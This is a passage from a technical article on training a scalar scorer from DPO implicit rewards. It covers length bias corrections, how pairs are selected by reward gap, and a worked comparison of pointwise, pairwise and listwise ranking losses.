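The prompts should resemble those the finished system will receive. They need no preference labels, so they can come from a log of real questions, as long as the developer removes any prompts used to test the teacher. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* used prompts from about 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

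The base model then generates a set of answers to each prompt, with the same instructions and sampling temperature (which controls randomness) as in deployment. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* sampled 16 answers per prompt, but from the tuned policy rather than the base model.

Next, the developer computes each answer's log-probability under the tuned policy and the reference model and subtracts the second from the first. Both models must receive the same tokens. A base model from another family may split text into tokens differently, so the developer must decode its answers to plain text and re-encode them with the teacher's tokeniser.

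The marker that ends an answer is easy to leave out of the implicit reward, but its log-ratio shows whether tuning made the model more likely to stop at that point, which is part of the preference the student should learn. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes this marker in an answer's token count whenever the marker's log-probability is in the total. Answers that hit the length limit have no end marker, so it is safer to drop them than to rank them against finished ones.

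### Standardising within the prompt

The last step puts the scores in each pool on a common scale:

zᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s

Here rᵢ is the implicit reward of answer i, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the pool. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for verifier rewards in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to one prompt. For answers A to D, with implicit rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 1.08, so the standardised scores are 1.27, 0.35, −0.12 and −1.50.

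As in the correlation with a verifier, standardising within each prompt removes both the prompt's unknown constant and β, so a student with a linear head has no prompt-dependent shift to learn. But dividing by the standard deviation also inflates small differences. Four answers with log-ratios of 10.2, 10.1, 10.05 and 9.9 get the same standardised scores as A to D, although their log-ratios barely differ. One remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean but divide by one standard deviation calculated over all the pools, which still removes β but keeps small differences small.

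Another option is to replace scores with ranks. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses −1 + 2·rank/m for a pool of m answers, where the worst answer has rank 1. A to D would get 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. In its experiment, models learned from comparisons generated from a known score, and using ranks gave higher accuracy, mainly when there was little data and on the pairs with the closest scores. However, those ranks came from the known score, so their order was always correct. A teacher's log-ratios are most likely to be in the wrong order when they are close, and ranking would enlarge those errors as well as the real differences.

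### Why the deployed model should write the answers

The student will have to choose between answers that one model wrote to the same prompt. These answers will share a style and much of their content, and a bad answer may differ from a good one by a single wrong step. If the training pools mix answers from a strong model and a weak one, the student can often rank them by identifying which model wrote each one, from formatting or recurring phrases, and learn little about telling good answers from near-misses.

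Answers from another model come from a noticeably different distribution than a model's own answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) compared models' own answers with answers from other sources on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The models assigned higher probability to their own answers in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) assembled 82,000 preference pairs for an explicit reward model. For some of the pairs, a stronger model wrote the bad answer, for example from a slightly off-topic prompt, and a weaker model wrote the good one. The paper reports that the good and bad answers would otherwise have been too easy to tell apart.

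*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared sources of candidate answers by training explicit reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences between pairs of answers, then using them to train Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning. With pairs written by Qwen3-8B-Base itself, the trained policy had a win rate of 26.8% and scored 0.304 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. With pairs written by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 22.4% and 0.280. Using both sources raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at 0.303. GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, and the paper suggests that the mixture may have taught the reward model to favor superficial features that such a judge rates highly.

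Ordinary validation may not reveal the problem of training on answers that don't come from the policy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained language-model judges on answers from three different models. Every judge improved on validation data from its own source, but only the one trained on the policy's own answers improved performance on the downstream task.

The teacher also has to be accurate on the base model's answers, but it may be most accurate on the tuned policy's. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* tested scorers on 500 pairs of the tuned policy's answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them, compared with 62.4% for an explicit model trained on the same preference data. Razin and colleagues usually found the reverse. The test probably overstated the implicit reward's accuracy, because each pair consisted of the answers it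 had scored highest and lowest out of 16, which left out pairs with similar scores. Even a real advantage on the tuned policy's answers might not carry over to the base model's.

### Long answers get extreme scores

The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so its size tends to grow with the length of the answer. Yang and colleagues consider this a critical flaw for ranking solutions to reasoning problems, where wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones.

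Whether long answers score too high or too low depends partly on which model generated them. When the tuned policy generates an answer, the average log-ratio of each new token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the total tends to rise with length. When the reference model generates it, the average is minus a KL divergence, so the total tends to fall. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, the tuned policy generated the answers, and the highest-scoring answer in a pool was on average 1,031 characters longer than the lowest-scoring one. A developer whose base model is also the teacher's reference model could find the opposite bias, and would need to measure it before correcting for it.

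The two usual corrections are to divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens and to subtract a fixed penalty per token. They can produce different rankings. The table adds lengths to answers A to D and uses a penalty of 0.004 per token.

| Answer | Tokens | Log-ratio | Implicit reward | Log-ratio per token | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.050 | 0.40 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.60 |
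| C | 40 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.34 |
| D | 500 | −10 | −1.0 | −0.020 | −3.00 |

Without correction, A is the best answer. Division puts C first and A third, while the penalty puts B first and A second.

*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, divides each answer's reward by its length in DPO training, so that differences in length do not contribute to the gap between two answers. But this changes the measure from an answer's total reward to its average reward per token. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports significantly worse results on two chat benchmarks after adding division to its own variant of DPO, and attributes them to this change. Division also lets padding raise a bad answer's score. If D gained another 500 tokens that tuning had made neither more nor less likely, its score would rise from −0.02 to −0.01.

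*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) penalized length by scoring each answer as its implicit reward minus α times its length in characters. A random search chose α so that the best and worst answers in the pools had nearly the same average length. At α = 0.023, the average difference fell from 1,031 characters to −21. The paper then trained a policy on the best and worst answers. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark was 13.3% without a penalty, 18.9% with the chosen α and 14.4% with twice that α. Doubling the penalty also cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876.

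No published work seems to compare the two corrections for a scalar student. A penalty is the more natural first choice because drift that adds up token by token is roughly proportional to length. However, the search for α assumes that good answers are no longer than bad ones. If people reasonably prefer fuller answers, the developer can instead choose the α that best predicts the human choices collected to test the teacher, and keep separate pairs for the final check. The developer has to choose α again if the base model or teacher changes.

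### When correcting length creates another bias

Lamparth and colleagues showed in 2026 that correcting one bias can push a model towards another, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against an explicit Skywork reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. With the largest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Models trained without the penalty kept their original confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

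This is probably because caveats take up words, so a length penalty discourages them and the remaining text sounds more certain. The penalty could also encourage sycophancy by favouring shorter replies. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and found that replies siding with the poster were about 125 characters shorter. However, sycophancy did not rise significantly in the training experiment.

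They also retested a published method that removes the overall relationship between length and score from a reward model. With answers to different prompts pooled together, the average size of the correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across five explicit reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Using the corrected scores to select answers to grade-school mathematics problems lowered one model's accuracy by 3.6 points.

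The student will only rank answers to the same prompt, so the developer should fit and check the length correction within prompts. It is also worth comparing the highest- and lowest-labelled answers for stated confidence, agreement with the user and, where possible, correctness. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating such checks on answers selected by the corrected score, with at least two generators.

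### Best against random, best against worst

A pool of 16 answers contains 120 pairs, but people often keep only one, pairing the best answer with either the worst or a random other answer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs. The target in that paper was an underlying reward or the scores of an explicit reward model, not a log-ratio.

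Let F(y) be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y, so that an answer at the 90th percentile has F = 0.9. The exact results assume that the rejected answer comes from a separate draw. With best-against-random pairs, the learned reward is then the logarithm of P_best(y)/P_base(y), plus a constant for the prompt. P_best is the probability that y is the best answer in a pool of N, and P_base is the base model's probability of writing y. With best-against-worst pairs, the probability of being the worst answer replaces P_base. If no single answer is very probable, the learned gap between answers with shares F₁ and F₂ is about

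(N − 1)·log(F₁/F₂) for best against random,

(N − 1)·[log(F₁/F₂) + log((1 − F₂)/(1 − F₁))] for best against worst.

Both rewards keep the true order of the answers but not the original spacing, because they depend only on each answer's percentile. They differ most at the top of the range, as these gaps for pools of four show.

| Answers compared | Best against random | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|
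| 99th and 90th percentile | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| 90th and 50th percentile | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 50th and 10th percentile | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Best-against-random pairs therefore mostly train a scorer to avoid bad answers, which is less useful for picking the best of several good ones. In practice, both answers come from the same pool and the higher-scoring one is always preferred, so the best-fitting gaps are again infinite. For models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the practical versions approach the formulas as N grows.

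Larger pools widen every margin between paired answers, which makes the order easier to learn from few examples. But they also lower connectivity, meaning that the training pairs cover fewer of the comparisons the scorer will have to make. When N is large, best-against-random data mostly compare a few top answers with everything else, and best-against-worst data mostly compare the two extremes. Both rarely compare two good answers, so the scorer has to infer their order indirectly.

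On artificial data, large pools worked better when there were few training pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, pools of two beat pools of eight by up to 10 points. Pukdee and colleagues then trained a linear head on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce the preferences of a Skywork reward model on UltraFeedback prompts. About 2,000 pairs from pools of 16 gave the same accuracy as about 8,000 pairs from pools of two, but needed twice as many generated answers. Small pools never overtook large ones in this experiment. Pairing the best answer with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when data were scarce, and about as well when data were plentiful.

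The learned gap between two answers also grows with the share of the base model's answers that fall between them. This is another reason to include near-misses, and suggests that the developer can improve a pool by changing its mix of answers. Adding more of the highest-scoring answers lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics, while adding low-scoring answers helped on a safety dataset.

The trade-off between margin and connectivity matters less with log-ratio labels. Pukdee and colleagues assume that the labeller names only the best answer, and perhaps the worst. Log-ratios give every answer in the pool a score, so the developer already has labels for all 120 pairs. Discarding 119 of them makes sense only if their labels are unreliable.

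### Selecting pairs by the size of the gap

Published recommendations on which pairs to keep seem contradictory. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend pairs with small gaps in implicit reward. For each pair in four datasets with existing preference labels, they subtracted the rejected answer's implicit reward from the preferred answer's, calculating both rewards with a DPO-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its reference model. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest values and trained a 2-billion-parameter explicit reward model on them, using the original labels. The table gives its accuracy on RewardBench.

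| Dataset | Lowest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

Training on the selected pairs always gave better results than training on a random tenth of the data, but it beat training on the full dataset only once. On Skywork, reasoning accuracy fell from 83.5% with all pairs to 61.4% with the selected ones. Dividing the log-ratios by length before selection lowered the overall Skywork result from 75.9% to 74.2%. Choosing the longest pairs gave 73.0%, so length explains only part of the benefit.

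Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with small gaps give larger training updates because the model is still undecided about them. But they sort by the signed gap, so they first select pairs in which the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward. Some of these pairs are mislabelled. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) describes a pair in which the correct answer was labelled "rejected". The correct answer had an implicit reward of −3.4 and the wrong answer −8.9, giving a signed gap of −5.5, so the rule would select this pair early. Mislabelled pairs may also explain why accuracy on SHP dropped to 62.8% when Qi and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest gaps. That subset still had about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback subset that reached 73.3%.

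Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2024), in *SeRA*, do the opposite and keep the pairs with the largest gaps, to remove noisy labels. They trained policies, not reward models. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, their selection scored 65.4, against 63.0 for repeated rounds of DPO without it. The rewards of a policy trained on large-gap pairs also correlated less with answer length.

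Pairs with large gaps are the safer choice for training a student on log-ratios, because the label is the sign of the gap. When the gap is small, the teacher's scores for the two answers are nearly equal, and the label may be little better than random. Qi and colleagues could learn from small-gap pairs because their labels did not come from the gap.

Extremely large gaps in score can also mislead, since the highest score in a huge pool may result from an error in the scorer. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt for DPO training. Pairing answers two standard deviations above and below the mean reward mostly worked better than pairing the highest and lowest answers. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 200 answers is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is about 1.8. Pools of 16 therefore rarely need their extremes removed.

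Dropping every near-tie would remove many of the near-misses that the student most needs to learn. A second scorer can help decide which ones to keep. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between implicit-reward gaps and an external reward model's gaps, and it gives low priority to any pair with a small gap on either. A less strict rule keeps a near-tie only if a verifier or a good public reward model clearly orders the pair the same way as the log-ratio.

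## Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses on one worked example

Once every answer in a pool has an implicit reward, the developer needs a loss, which measures how badly the student's scores fit these labels and which training reduces. Some losses penalise the student much more than others for ranking the wrong answer first, a mistake it can make even when its squared error, the obvious choice of loss, is small on average.

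Answers A to D, with the implicit rewards calculated from their log-ratios, can show the difference. Suppose that two students score them as follows.

| Answer | Teacher reward | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| D | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Each student misorders one of the six pairs. Student A's scores are all fairly close to the teacher's, but it swaps the top two answers, so best-of-four selection would return answer B. Student B gets the top two exactly right and swaps the bottom two, so selection would return answer A.

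In the formulas below, fᵢ is the student's score for answer i, rᵢ is the teacher's reward and n is the number of answers in the pool.

### Where ranking losses come from

Ranking losses come from information retrieval, the field behind search engines. A search engine scores each document against the user's query and lists the documents by score. Human raters grade some documents for relevance, and researchers train the scorer to put the best-graded documents first. For language models, the prompt replaces the query and the candidate answers replace the documents.

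Researchers could not train directly on the quality of the sorted list. A small change in one document's score usually leaves the order unchanged, but sometimes it makes two documents swap places. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) explains that measures of list quality are therefore either flat or discontinuous everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Ranking losses are smooth substitutes for these measures.

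*Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*, a survey by Liu (2009), gives the usual division into pointwise, pairwise and listwise approaches. A pointwise loss compares each score with its own target, a pairwise loss uses two scores at a time, and a listwise loss uses the whole list. These categories can overlap (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026, *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*). LambdaRank, described below, is both pairwise and listwise.

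### Squared error on scores and on differences

The simplest pointwise loss is the squared error between the student's score and the standardised reward zᵢ:

L = (1/n)·Σᵢ (fᵢ − zᵢ)²

*Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* credits the use of pointwise regression in search to Cossock and Zhang, who fitted relevance grades this way. Training moves each score towards its target, with a gradient proportional to the distance between them. Once the student has scored an answer, computing this gradient takes one subtraction and one multiplication.

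The two students' scores above are in the teacher's original units, which give a mean squared error of 0.30 for student A and 1.125 for student B. In standardised units, the errors are 0.26 and 0.96. Student B does badly because squaring magnifies its two large errors of 1.5. Mean squared error weights an error on answer D the same as an error on answer A, although a selector with a decent scorer would almost never return answer D.

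Standardising the labels removes any constant or scale in the teacher's rewards, but an offset in the student's scores still adds to the loss. If the student's scores are all 1 too high, the loss is 1, even if the ranking and the gaps between scores are perfect.

Standardising also makes an answer's target depend on the other answers in the pool. Answer B has a target of 0.35 in the pool of four, but its target would have been 0.98 if the base model had not written answer A. The student scores each answer on its own, so it cannot predict this change and can only learn an average. Larger pools reduce the problem because their means and standard deviations vary less.

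Fitting the differences between scores removes the offset:

L = (2/(n(n−1)))·Σ over pairs of ((fᵢ − fⱼ) − (rᵢ − rⱼ))²

This loss is 0.79 for student A and 3.00 for student B. It can be computed without going through the pairs. If eᵢ = fᵢ − rᵢ is the error on answer i and ē is the average error in the pool, the loss equals (2/(n−1))·Σᵢ (eᵢ − ē)². This is squared error after subtracting the average error, and the amount of arithmetic grows with n rather than n². Training moves a score only if its error differs from the average.

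Adding a constant to all the student's scores or all the teacher's rewards doesn't change the loss, but multiplying the rewards by a constant does. A developer who trains on several teachers, or who doesn't know β, should therefore first divide the rewards by a single standard deviation calculated over all the pools. With both versions of squared error, the student learns the teacher's margins, meaning the gaps between the rewards for different answers.

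### Pairwise logistic loss with hard labels

If only the order matters, the student needs to learn which answer of each pair is better. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced a loss for this in a neural network called RankNet, which they trained for a commercial search engine. Their real data contained 17,004 queries with up to 1,000 documents each. With hard labels, which record only the winner, the loss is

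L = average of log(1 + exp(−(fᵢ − fⱼ))) over pairs with rᵢ > rⱼ

This is the same as −log σ(fᵢ − fⱼ), the Bradley–Terry loss that developers use for explicit reward models. For each pair, the gradient pushes the better answer's score up and the worse one's down with equal strength, 1 − σ(fᵢ − fⱼ), which is the probability of the wrong order under the student's scores. It is close to 1 when the worse answer scores much higher, 0.5 for a tie and close to 0 when the better answer scores much higher.

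The pairwise loss is 0.35 for student A and 0.48 for student B. Each student ranks one pair in the wrong order, student A by only 0.2 and student B by 1.5. The gradient of that pair's loss with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.55 for student A and 0.82 for student B. Training would therefore correct student B's mistake more strongly, even though only student A's mistake affects best-of-four selection.

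Hard labels depend only on the order of the teacher's rewards, so rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 give the same six labels as rewards of 100, 3, 2 and 1. Adding a constant to all the student's scores doesn't change the loss, but rescaling them does. As with Bradley–Terry training on unanimous judges, the best-fitting gaps between scores are infinite, so the width of the gaps in practice depends on the amount of training and the limits of the model.

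Another pairwise loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − (fᵢ − fⱼ)), which *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* traces to RankSVM. It is zero once fᵢ exceeds fⱼ by at least 1. The formula fixes this gap at 1 whatever the teacher's scores are, so this loss also keeps only the teacher's order. The total over the six pairs is 1.6 for student A and 3.0 for student B.

Running the student on both answers of all 120 pairs in a pool of 16 would take 240 forward passes for only 16 different answers. In *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006), Burges, Ragno and Le avoided this repetition by scoring each document once, summing the gradients with respect to its score from all its pairs, and then doing one backward pass per document. This made RankNet training on web-search data 5.1 times as fast for a one-layer network and 8.0 times as fast for a two-layer one. For a student built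 on a language model, the 120 score subtractions take very little compute compared with the 16 forward passes, so the number of pairs hardly affects the total compute as long as the program scores each answer only once.

### Soft labels taken from the teacher

RankNet's loss also accepts a probability as the label. If p is the target probability that answer i should rank above answer j, the loss for the pair is

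L = −p·log σ(fᵢ − fⱼ) − (1 − p)·log(1 − σ(fᵢ − fⱼ))

Burges and colleagues suggested measuring p by asking several people about each pair. A teacher can supply p directly as the Bradley–Terry probability σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), which is 0.73 for A over B and 0.62 for B over C.

The force on the pair is now p − σ(fᵢ − fⱼ), which is zero when the student's gap equals the teacher's. On answers B and C, student A's gap is 1.3 and the teacher's is 0.5. A hard label would push the two scores further apart with a force of 0.21, while a soft label pulls them together with a force of 0.16.

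Averaged over the six pairs, the loss is 0.52 for student A and 0.72 for student B. The lowest possible value is 0.46 because the labels are themselves uncertain. Adding a constant to the teacher's rewards doesn't change the labels, but scaling the rewards does. With a β of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the student would learn that A and B are almost equally good.

Soft labels keep the teacher's margins, but they penalize an error on a small gap much more than an error of the same size on a large one. If the teacher's gap is 3 and the student's is 6, the loss for the pair rises by 0.10 above its minimum. If the teacher has a tie and the student's gap is 3, it rises by 0.86. Squared error would be 9 in both cases. Soft labels suit a student that will rank answers, since the exact size of a very large gap rarely affects which answer ranks higher.

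Probabilities from human votes can contradict one another, and then no set of scores fits them all. In RankNet's formula, probabilities pᵢⱼ and pⱼₖ imply

pᵢₖ = pᵢⱼ·pⱼₖ / (1 + 2·pᵢⱼ·pⱼₖ − pᵢⱼ − pⱼₖ)

With 0.73 for A over B and 0.62 for B over C, this gives 0.82 for A over C, which equals σ(1.5). A teacher's soft labels always pass this test because they come from a single set of scores, so a student with enough capacity can fit all of them perfectly. Burges and colleagues also prove that the labels for neighbouring answers in a ranking determine the rest, so only three of the six labels here are independent.

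### ListNet and the chance of coming first

A listwise loss can ask which answer is best in the whole pool. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, introduced one called ListNet. It turns a list of scores into top-one probabilities, which are the chances of each answer coming first:

P(i) = exp(rᵢ)/Σₖ exp(rₖ) for the teacher and Q(i) = exp(fᵢ)/Σₖ exp(fₖ) for the student

The loss is the cross-entropy between P and Q, L = −Σᵢ P(i)·log Q(i). Its negative gradient with respect to each score is P(i) − Q(i), so training raises an answer's score when the student gives that answer too small a chance of coming first. With two answers in the list, the loss is equivalent to RankNet's. Computation grows linearly with the length of the list, which Cao and colleagues contrast with quadratic growth for RankNet.

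| Answer | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The loss is nearly the same for student A (1.163) and student B (1.173). It penalizes student B's swap at the bottom less than the earlier losses did, because neither swapped answer is likely to come first. The largest force is 0.11 for student B and 0.24 for student A.

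The near-tie depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all the scores before calculating the probabilities raises the teacher's probability for answer A from 0.61 to 0.84, and the loss becomes 1.02 for student A and 0.66 for student B. A larger multiplier concentrates the loss more on the top of the list. Since β sets the original scale and may be unknown, a developer has to choose this multiplier anyway.

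Adding a constant to the teacher's rewards or the student's scores leaves the ListNet loss unchanged. The loss is lowest when the gaps between the student's scores match the teacher's, so it preserves the margins, but errors among answers with almost no chance of coming first barely raise it. *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) describes having the minimum at finite gaps as a defect. ListNet penalises a student for ranking two answers correctly with a wider gap than the teacher's. That penalty is pointless if only the order matters, but copying the teacher's margins requires it.

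The multiplier also corresponds to guidance strength in steering. Suppose the base model writes the four answers equally often and guidance of strength λ multiplies each answer's probability by exp(λ·score). The steered probabilities are then ListNet's top-one probabilities with multiplier λ. The loss minus its lowest possible value is the KL divergence between the teacher-steered and student-steered distributions.

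| λ | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Student A is the better guide when λ is small, and student B when λ is large. A result in *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) explains why A is better at small λ. They prove that for weak guidance the divergence is approximately (λ²/2)·Var(r − f), with the variance taken over the base model's answers. Up to a constant factor, this is the squared error on differences, so that loss is well suited to weak guidance. They were steering diffusion and flow models with a combination of reward scores that are easy to compute, and their target was a true reward that is hard to evaluate, not a log-ratio.

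### Plackett–Luce likelihood, or ListMLE

Xia and colleagues proposed their own loss, ListMLE, which uses the teacher's complete order but not the rewards. It relies on the Plackett–Luce model of rankings, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. The model fills the places from the top down. It chooses the first answer with ListNet's top-one probabilities, removes it, chooses the second from those that remain, and so on. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that this process gives the teacher's order:

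L = Σₖ [log(exp(f₍ₖ₎) + … + exp(f₍ₙ₎)) − f₍ₖ₎]

Here f₍ₖ₎ is the student's score for the answer that the teacher ranks in place k. At each place, training raises the score of the answer the teacher ranks there and lowers the scores of the answers ranked below it, especially the high ones. Once the answers are sorted by teacher reward, calculating the loss takes time proportional to n.

| Place | Student A | Student B |
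|---|---|---|
| First | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.44 | 1.70 |
| Total | 1.80 | 2.75 |

The last place adds no loss, since only one answer is left. Student B has a lower loss for the first place, but its higher loss for the third place outweighs this. The total ListMLE loss is therefore lower for the student that returns the wrong answer, even though the formula starts from the top of the list.

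Lan, Zhu and colleagues described the same problem with five documents in *Position-Aware ListMLE* (2014). One scorer swapped the best two documents and the other reversed the last three. ListMLE gave the first scorer a loss of 3.21 and the second 4.72, although the standard measure of search quality, which gives more credit for the top places, favoured the second. They proposed multiplying each place's term in the loss by a weight that decreases down the list. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the losses in the example above become 5.17 for student A and 4.79 for student B, which reverses the result. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 do not fall steeply enough to reverse it. The extreme case keeps only the first term, which trains the student to identify the best answer and ignores the order of the rest.

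Like the logistic loss with hard labels, ListMLE depends only on the teacher's order, and widening the gaps between the fitted scores in that order always lowers the loss. It also requires a strict order, so it treats near-ties in the teacher's scores the same as large gaps.

### LambdaRank and weights for the top of the list

*Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* explains the need for a top-weighted loss with an example that closely fits best-of-N selection. Suppose only two of n documents are relevant, and a ranker succeeds if it puts either of them first. A ranker that puts one relevant document first and the other last succeeds, although it makes n − 2 pairwise errors. Moving the relevant documents to second and third place leaves only two pairwise errors, but the ranker then fails. With 16 candidates, training on pairwise errors could make this change because it reduces the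 number of errors from 14 to 2.

The solution, LambdaRank, starts from RankNet's forces. At each step it sorts the answers by the student's current scores and multiplies the force on each pair by the amount that a chosen quality measure would change if the two answers swapped places. The usual measure is NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain:

DCG = Σᵢ (2^(label of answer i) − 1)/log₂(1 + place of answer i)

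DCG adds up the gains of the answers, weighted by their place in the list. An answer's gain rises steeply with its label. The first place counts fully, the second 63%, the third 50% and the fourth 43%. NDCG is the DCG divided by the highest DCG possible for that list, so a perfect order scores 1.

Search engines typically use labels from 0 to 4, but implicit rewards can be negative, so this example adds 1.0 to each. The labels are then 3, 2, 1.5 and 0, and the gains are 7, 3, 1.83 and 0. Student A's ranking has an NDCG of 0.85, and student B's has 0.99.

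Student A's wrong pair has a weight of 0.151, because answers A and B differ greatly in gain and occupy the top two places. Student B's wrong pair has a weight of 0.013. After weighting, the forces on the two pairs are 0.083 and 0.011, so the force on student A's pair is about eight times as large. Under RankNet, the force was larger on student B's pair.

Multiplying each pair's logistic loss by its weight and summing gives 0.21 for student A and 0.18 for student B. These totals are only roughly comparable because each student's own ranking determines the weights. LambdaRank specifies the forces directly, so it does not require a single formula for the loss. Burges describes an empirical check that trained models had reached a maximum of NDCG. The researchers moved the model's parameters slightly in random directions and looked for any improvement in NDCG. Finding none in 459 directions gives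 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of directions would improve it.

The teacher's margins affect each pair's weight, but they do not set targets for the gaps between the student's scores. LambdaRank therefore trains the student to order the answers, with the most weight on the top ranks. Adding a constant to all the student's scores has no effect. Adding a constant to all the teacher's rewards also has no effect if the labels are measured from the lowest reward in the pool, but rescaling the rewards changes the gains. The loss uses every pair, but the student needs only one pass per answer.

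Burges notes that a developer can replace NDCG with another measure by changing the weights. For best-of-N, an obvious choice is the teacher's reward for the answer that the student ranks first. A pair's weight would then be the difference between its two rewards if one of the answers is currently first, and zero otherwise. Student A's wrong pair would get a weight of 1.0 and student B's would get zero. But only 15 of the 120 pairs in a pool of 16 would contribute at each step, which leaves most of the labels unused. NDCG weights are a compromise, since they emphasize pairs that involve top-ranked answers but still use other pairs.

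### How much the top of the list matters

The table shows the losses for the two students. The last two columns show the same losses for a student that reproduces the teacher's rewards exactly and for one that doubles them.

| Loss | Student A | Student B | Exact copy | Doubled copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.30 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.56 |
| Squared error on differences | 0.79 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.13 |
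| Logistic, hard labels | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Logistic, soft labels | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| ListNet | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| ListMLE | 1.80 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| LambdaRank with NDCG weights | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Doubling the scores doubles every margin but keeps the order. It raises the loss for soft labels, ListNet and both kinds of squared error, which train the model to match the teacher's margins. It lowers the loss for hard labels, ListMLE and LambdaRank, which train the model to match the teacher's order.

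Only the LambdaRank loss is lower for student B, the one that returns the best of the four answers. But whether student B is the better scorer depends on how many answers the selector chooses from. The next table shows the average teacher reward of the returned answer when the selector chooses from a random N of the four.

| N | Perfect ranking | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
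| 2 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With two candidates, every pair is equally likely to come up, and student B's mistake is worse because answers C and D differ by 1.5, while answers A and B differ by only 1.0. With three or four candidates, student B's mistake never matters because there is always an answer better than both C and D. Student A does worse with four candidates than with three because the four always include both of the answers it confuses.

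The right amount of top-weighting depends on N relative to the size of the training pools. If a developer trains on pools of 16 and deploys best-of-16, nearly all the weight should go to the top few places. If the system will choose from only four answers, the best answer in a training pool of 16 would be among them only a quarter of the time, so the middle of the list also matters, and very steep weights would count it too little.

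### From search to language-model tuning

Language-model tuning methods adopted ranking losses mostly without using their old names. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO uses RankNet's pairwise logistic loss, that a version of SLiC uses RankSVM's hinge loss, and that PRO uses ListMLE. The DPO paper had already given a Plackett–Luce version but had not tested it.

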